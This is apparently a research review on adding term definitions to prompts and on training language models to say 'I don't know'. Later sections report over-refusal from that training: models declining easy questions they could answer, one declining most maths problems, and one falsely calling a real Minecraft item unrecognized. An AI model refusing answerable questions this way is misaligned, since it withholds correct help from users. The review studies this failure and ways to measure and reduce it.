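Wu and Xiao tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on the vocabulary of a fictional trading desk and restaurant group. Adding the source's own definitions to the prompt raised the model's accuracy on 761 questions from 69.9% to 96.6%, correcting 209 of its 229 errors and introducing 6 new ones. Paraphrases that a model wrote from the source worked almost as well, at 94.9%.

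Real contracts were harder. Adding the contract's definitions raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy on 1,500 questions from 78.7% to 84.0%, correcting 163 of 320 errors but causing 83 new ones. Some definitions depend on other parts of a contract, such as an exhibit, which the prompt may leave out. Models wrote the questions and answer keys, so faulty questions probably account for other errors. When two other models checked 20 of the questions against the sources, both agreed with the answer key on only 13.

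A definition can also help when a model recognizes the term. Recasting is a language-teaching technique in which the teacher repeats a learner's sentence in corrected form without pointing out the mistake. Sastre and Rosá told Llama 3.1 8B to use recasting when responding to sentences by schoolchildren learning English. When the prompt gave only the technique's name, the model recast 17% of the faulty sentences and explicitly corrected 78%. It recast 94% when the prompt included eight paragraphs of definitions.

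However, it then overused the technique, also recasting 82% of the sentences that contained no mistakes. In 37% of its responses, it omitted the follow-up question that the prompt required. A shorter definition might have caused fewer of these problems, but none of the five prompts in the comparison included one.

### When models fall back on an older meaning

When a prompt gives a common word a new meaning, a model may still use the usual one. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) redefined 150 familiar Mandarin nouns. In one prompt, for example, the word for "programmer" meant "apple". Nine models translated sentences containing these nouns into English, using only the new meaning in 75% of translations and only the old one in 19%.

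| How the prompt presented the new meaning | Translations using only the new meaning |
|---|---|
| With an instruction to use it even if it conflicts with standard Mandarin | 84% |
| As a plain dictionary entry | 82% |
| As part of a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 78% |
| As a rule in a language game | 72% |
| With an instruction to ignore new rules | 60% |

The 75% average includes the prompt that told models to ignore the new meaning. Without that prompt, the average is 79%. Results varied much more by model than by prompt, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 98% for Gemma 3 27B across all five prompts. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5, with thinking off, used the new meaning about 98% of the time when not told to ignore it.

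Models used the new meaning for 71% of the most common nouns and 79% of the least common. Even the least common included words such as "zebra" and "jellyfish", which any of these models would know. A rare term should have weaker associations to override, so supplying its definition should work better. The greater risk is that a model will ignore the special meaning of an ordinary word, such as "Trademarks" in the contract that Wu and Xiao describe.

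Wu and colleagues also varied the wording and position of the definition. Changing "means" to "may mean" reduced use of the new meaning from 75% to 57%, most sharply where the sentence favored the old meaning. Repeating the definition five times in one place didn't help. Placing one copy before the instructions and another after the sentence raised use of the new meaning to 87%, compared with 75% for two copies together in the middle.

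They recommend leaving an unsuitable meaning out of the prompt instead of telling the model to ignore it. When told to ignore the meaning, GPT-5.5 used it 29% of the time without thinking and 0% with thinking. But two Qwen models with thinking on used the supplied meaning almost every time, whatever the instruction.

### Glossaries in translation

Translation systems can add definitions or approved translations to the prompt automatically. *Leveraging Domain Knowledge at Inference Time for LLM Translation* (2025) describes a system that searches a bilingual glossary for exact matches to words in the source text. It puts the matching entries into the prompt with three worked examples from the same field, and the model chooses the most suitable translation. The paper cites a trial on COVID-19 texts in which glossary entries improved both the use of the right terms and human ratings. Exact matching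 may miss terms that appear in the plural or another inflected form.

Glossaries are less effective when an entry lists several translations. In *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025), GPT-4.1 without the glossary used one of the listed translations 86.9% of the time, but the correct one only 43.5% of the time. With the glossary, it used a listed translation 98.2% of the time, but the researchers conclude that it still couldn't reliably choose the right one for the context.

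Models don't always use the supplied terms either. Wu and colleagues cite a test by Di Natale and colleagues on legal translation from Italian into South Tyrolean German, in which the best model used the supplied terms only 64.5% of the time. They also cite work by Lu and colleagues on which entries to include when a prompt has room for only a few. Favoring less frequent words improved translation more than the other selection methods did, which fits the idea that entries help most with words that are rare in a model's training data.

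*It Takes Two* (2025) tested translation from English into German, Spanish and Russian, and found that letting a model apply a glossary flexibly often produced better translations than enforcing every term. A legal translator might still prefer strict enforcement, since a near-synonym can change what a contract means.

### Training one token on definitions

Long definitions take up space in every prompt. Sastre and Rosá instead add a new entry to the model's vocabulary, called a concept token, that stands for the term. They replace the term with this token throughout a set of definitions, then train only the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. Afterward, a user can put the token in a prompt instead of the definitions.

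The token worked better for recasting than the name of the technique but not as well as the full definitions, and the model recast 62% of the faulty sentences. It also corrected 54% of the sentences that had no mistakes, compared with 90% when it was given the full definitions. It asked the required follow-up question 98% of the time.

The token was much worse at storing facts. Sastre and Rosá trained a token on a 35-page article about the Austral Tower, a fictional landmark in Montevideo. The model usually described a famous tower connected with the city, but it often invented names, dates and heights. With a token for the Eiffel Tower, the model answered accurately, presumably because it had already learned those facts. For a rare term, the method could therefore produce a definition with the right general meaning but wrong details. Text in the prompt takes more space but gives the model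 the exact details.

### Background text the model writes for itself

*When Not to Trust Language Models* tested GenRead, a method in which a model writes a passage relevant to a question, then uses the passage to answer. The paper reports sizeable gains on PopQA for GPT-3, especially davinci-003, but little or no improvement for smaller models. Accuracy on less popular subjects stayed low even with GenRead. Writing a passage may help a model recall related facts, much as thinking does, but it can't add a fact that isn't in the model's weights. GenRead was also slow, taking a 20-billion-parameter model 70 seconds per question.

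In a more recent study by Wu and Xiao, DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 70.8% when it wrote its own explanation of each term without seeing the source. The explanations corrected 86 errors and caused 79. On 180 questions where shared wording didn't point to one of the options, the model's explanations lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 54.4%, while the source definitions raised it to 91.1%.

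This is an unusually hard test of the method, because the researchers made up the local meanings and the model couldn't have learned them. A passage written by the model might help more with a real term whose definition it has partly learned. But a wrong passage can make an error harder to notice, since the final answer will agree with it.

### Asking first whether a term exists

Jung and Gonen found that models treated invented terms as real less often when asked whether the terms existed than when asked what they meant. This suggests a two-step prompt: "Does the term 'moonmilk' actually exist? If you are unsure, say so and stop. Otherwise, define it." But Jung and Gonen asked the two questions separately, so their results don't show whether combining them helps. A model that wrongly confirms a term in the first step might define it more confidently in the second.

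In *Method-Based Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Su (2025) gave GPT-4o a similar rule, which was to check whether software exists before explaining how to use it. Su reports better factual verification, but the test used only two invented software names, too few to estimate how often the rule works. A larger trial should also include rare real terms, to measure how often the rule leads the model to reject them.

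## Trials of training models to say they do not know

Developers can also train a model to abstain, so that users don't have to ask for caution in every prompt. The basic recipe has three steps:

1. Ask the model each training question several times and check its answers.
2. Keep the correct answer as the training target if the model gets the question right reliably, and otherwise replace it with "I don't know".
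3. Fine-tune the model on these targets and test it on new questions.

*R-Tuning* (2023) was an early trial, run on models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters. One variant declined to answer nearly all of a set of unanswerable questions, while ordinary fine-tuned models tried to answer most of them.

The result depends on the cutoff developers choose in step 2. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025, *TruthRL*) sampled 256 answers to each question for their version of R-Tuning and used "I don't know" as the training answer only if all 256 were wrong. A question the model got right even once kept its correct answer, so the training still taught the model to answer some questions it almost always got wrong.

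### Labels on unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested how the target responses used in fine-tuning affect a model's later answers. They measured how unfamiliar each TriviaQA question was to Llama 2 7B by counting the model's wrong answers in 12 attempts. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model, changing only the target responses.

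| Targets in fine-tuning | Responses as new questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to all questions | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | More "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" targets, placed at random | No change in how often the model abstained |

The third copy learned to abstain but did not learn when it should. Teaching a model to abstain selectively therefore depends on which examples are labeled "I don't know", as well as how many.

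Kang and colleagues argue that a model can't easily learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions, so it learns whatever response works best across all of them and gives that response when it later gets other unfamiliar questions. In a multiple-choice version, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were always B or C. The model chose B and C more often on unfamiliar test questions, although the correct answers to the familiar training questions had included all four letters.

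### Rewards that separate abstention from error

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly:

| Score for correct / abstaining / wrong | Expected score for guessing | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 | 0 |
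| 1 / 0 / −1 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 | 0 |

The first rule rewards guessing, as most benchmarks do. Under the second, a model does better to abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 50%, the same threshold as in AA-Omniscience's index.

TruthRL, a training method by Wei and colleagues, scores a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. For each question, it samples a group of responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it reinforces an abstention when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. When Wei and colleagues instead scored abstentions −1, the same as wrong answers, the model soon stopped abstaining.

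Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were trained on the CRAG question set and tested on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives average results, as shares of all questions, for the models answering without retrieval.

| Training | Llama, wrong | Llama, correct | Qwen, wrong | Qwen, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 32.1% | 61.4% | 22.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 75.2% | 24.8% | 78.7% | 21.3% |
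| R-Tuning | 33.5% | 19.9% | 11.3% | 9.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scored as wrong | 63.3% | 36.7% | 70.6% | 28.6% |
| TruthRL | 20.5% | 31.0% | 12.9% | 18.6% |

TruthRL removed most of the wrong answers, but correct answers also fell by 1 point for Llama and 4 points for Qwen. The drops are larger, about 6 and 10 points, compared with the models trained only for accuracy. R-Tuning reduced correct answers far more.

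Wei and colleagues don't break these results down by rarity. They do report results on a set of hard questions, where the Llama model, given retrieved documents, abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. Almost no method could answer those questions, so we can't tell from them whether the training also suppressed correct answers.

#### Checking answers against retrieved documents

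Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave a response 1 point if nothing in it contradicted documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. A model could therefore get a perfect score by always answering "I don't know", but a penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities discourages this.

Training reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on PopQA from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions. The published figures imply that correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3% and correct ones from about 49% to 44%. When the researchers told the trained model to guess, its accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training, so it had kept its knowledge but withheld some of it.

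The method also worked on longer answers, which are closer to definitions. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. A model trained this way might give the general meaning of a rare term and leave out the details it is likely to get wrong. Chen and colleagues don't report results by popularity, although PopQA includes page views for every subject.

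#### Rewarding each step of the thinking

Two other methods try to make a model's reasoning more accurate without rewarding abstention. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) found that models trained to reason often hallucinated more than similar models without that training. Their method rewards a correct final answer and also scores each sentence of the reasoning: 1 if a supplied Wikipedia passage supports it, −1 if the passage contradicts it, and 0 otherwise.

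In Li and Ng's tests, the method raised Qwen 2.5 7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 58.4%. The model's accuracy at telling correct answers from hallucinated ones rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Neither figure measures whether the model lost correct answers about obscure facts, and Li and Ng give no breakdown by rarity. When *Beyond Math and Code* applied the method to four other models, their PopQA accuracy rose by 0.4 to 4.8 points, so there was no sign of a loss.

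*Beyond Math and Code* replaces the Wikipedia passage with an automated count of how often the subject and object of each sentence appear near each other in Wikipedia. A sentence loses 0.2 points if the count is zero and gains 0.1 if it is at least 20. A separate reward for the final answer penalizes a refusal as much as an error. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of six models and five question sets. But the main results don't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so they don't show how much hallucination fell.

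This is the only one of the four recent trials with results by popularity. Accuracy on PopQA rose more for popular subjects than for obscure ones. The reward itself may put rare facts at a disadvantage, because it penalizes sentences with no matches even when they are true. When the researchers checked 700 sentences by hand, 24% of those with no matches were true.

### The risk of general caution

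The main objection to abstention training is that a model may become so cautious about anything unfamiliar that it withholds correct answers about rare terms. In an extreme case, a model trained on CRAG with R-Tuning declined 91.3% of the problems in a mathematics test, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The version trained with TruthRL declined 2.7% and answered 84.6% correctly.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to decline questions it can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of easy and hard questions, with a penalty for wrong answers. On 500 new questions of the kind it could answer, the median probability that it would attempt an answer fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the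 time.

Penalties on the hard questions caused the model to stop answering, even when the questions were easy. When the researchers removed the rewards for the hard questions, the model kept answering. Whether the model answers appears to depend on a signal shared by all questions, so lowering it for hard questions lowers it for easy ones too. As the model stops answering, its average training score rises toward zero, which looks like progress. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

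Che and colleagues chose a training mix on which answering every question would lose points. They suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse partly because answering every question may not have lost points on its data. That may not be the whole explanation, since before training both of TruthRL's models gave more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG without retrieval.

Rare terms could be especially vulnerable if the shared signal is familiarity. The familiarity measure in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) is tied to popularity, and a model that relied on a similar signal could decline to define a rare term it had learned. Jung and Gonen's results are consistent with this worry, since the models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones.

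### Replies to the objection

A model can abstain more often without giving fewer correct answers. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model learned to refuse more unanswerable questions in a set based on PopQA, while its accuracy on answerable ones stayed about the same. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama abstained more and hallucinated on 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

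Another approach is to improve the training signal. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) estimates the model's chance of answering each question correctly and sets the reward for abstaining at roughly one minus that chance. The reward is about 0.8 when the chance is 20% and 0.1 when it is 90%. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) traces over-refusal to conflicting training labels and reduces it by also considering how certain the model's answers are and how its knowledge changes during training. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) adds training examples that are hard but answerable. For rare terms, this would mean including many that the model can define correctly.

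A more fundamental change is to train the model to answer every question and decide afterward which answers to show. Che and colleagues trained their model to report its confidence and applied a confidence threshold only when the model was in use. The small model then answered about 80% of well-known questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy also rose.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* takes a similar approach, training three models only for accuracy and using a separate classifier to withhold doubtful answers. When TruthRL answered the same share of questions, this system's error rate on the answered questions was 1.5 points lower on average, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Developers can lower the classifier's threshold for users who want tentative definitions of rare terms and can check them, whereas retraining TruthRL with different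 rewards for abstaining hardly changed how often it answered.

### Measuring selective abstention

Even withholding answers at random lowers a model's hallucination rate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* therefore recommends reporting coverage, the share of questions answered, together with the error rate among those answers, and comparing models at the same coverage.

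Researchers can also check whether abstentions replaced wrong answers or right ones by asking the same questions with abstention forbidden. Of the questions that the TruthRL model declined in that study, the original model had answered about 84% incorrectly and the other 16% correctly.

Even this figure could hide a blanket refusal to answer questions about rare terms. TruthRL's three models answered 73% to 90% of TriviaQA questions, which are mostly about familiar subjects, but only 20% to 43% of PopQA questions. The models have learned less about obscure subjects, so they should answer fewer questions about them, but excessive caution would produce the same pattern. The following invented example has 100 common terms and 100 rare ones.

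| Model's policy | Common terms: right / wrong / declined | Rare terms: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 80 / 20 / 0 | 20 / 80 / 0 |
| Declines every rare term | 80 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Declines when its own answer is doubtful | 70 / 10 / 20 | 10 / 10 / 80 |

The last two policies both give 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones and abstain 100 times, and in both cases 80 of the withheld answers would have been wrong. Only the breakdown by term frequency shows that one policy withholds every correct definition of a rare term, while the other gives half of those definitions.

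A test of rare terms should count denials that a term exists separately from abstentions, because otherwise a model could score well by claiming that real terms don't exist. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about items added to the game Minecraft after the models' training data was collected. Qwen3 32B responded that copper horse armor, a real item, was "not a recognized item in the game". The paper doesn't count this as a correct abstention, because the model had no basis for ruling the item out.
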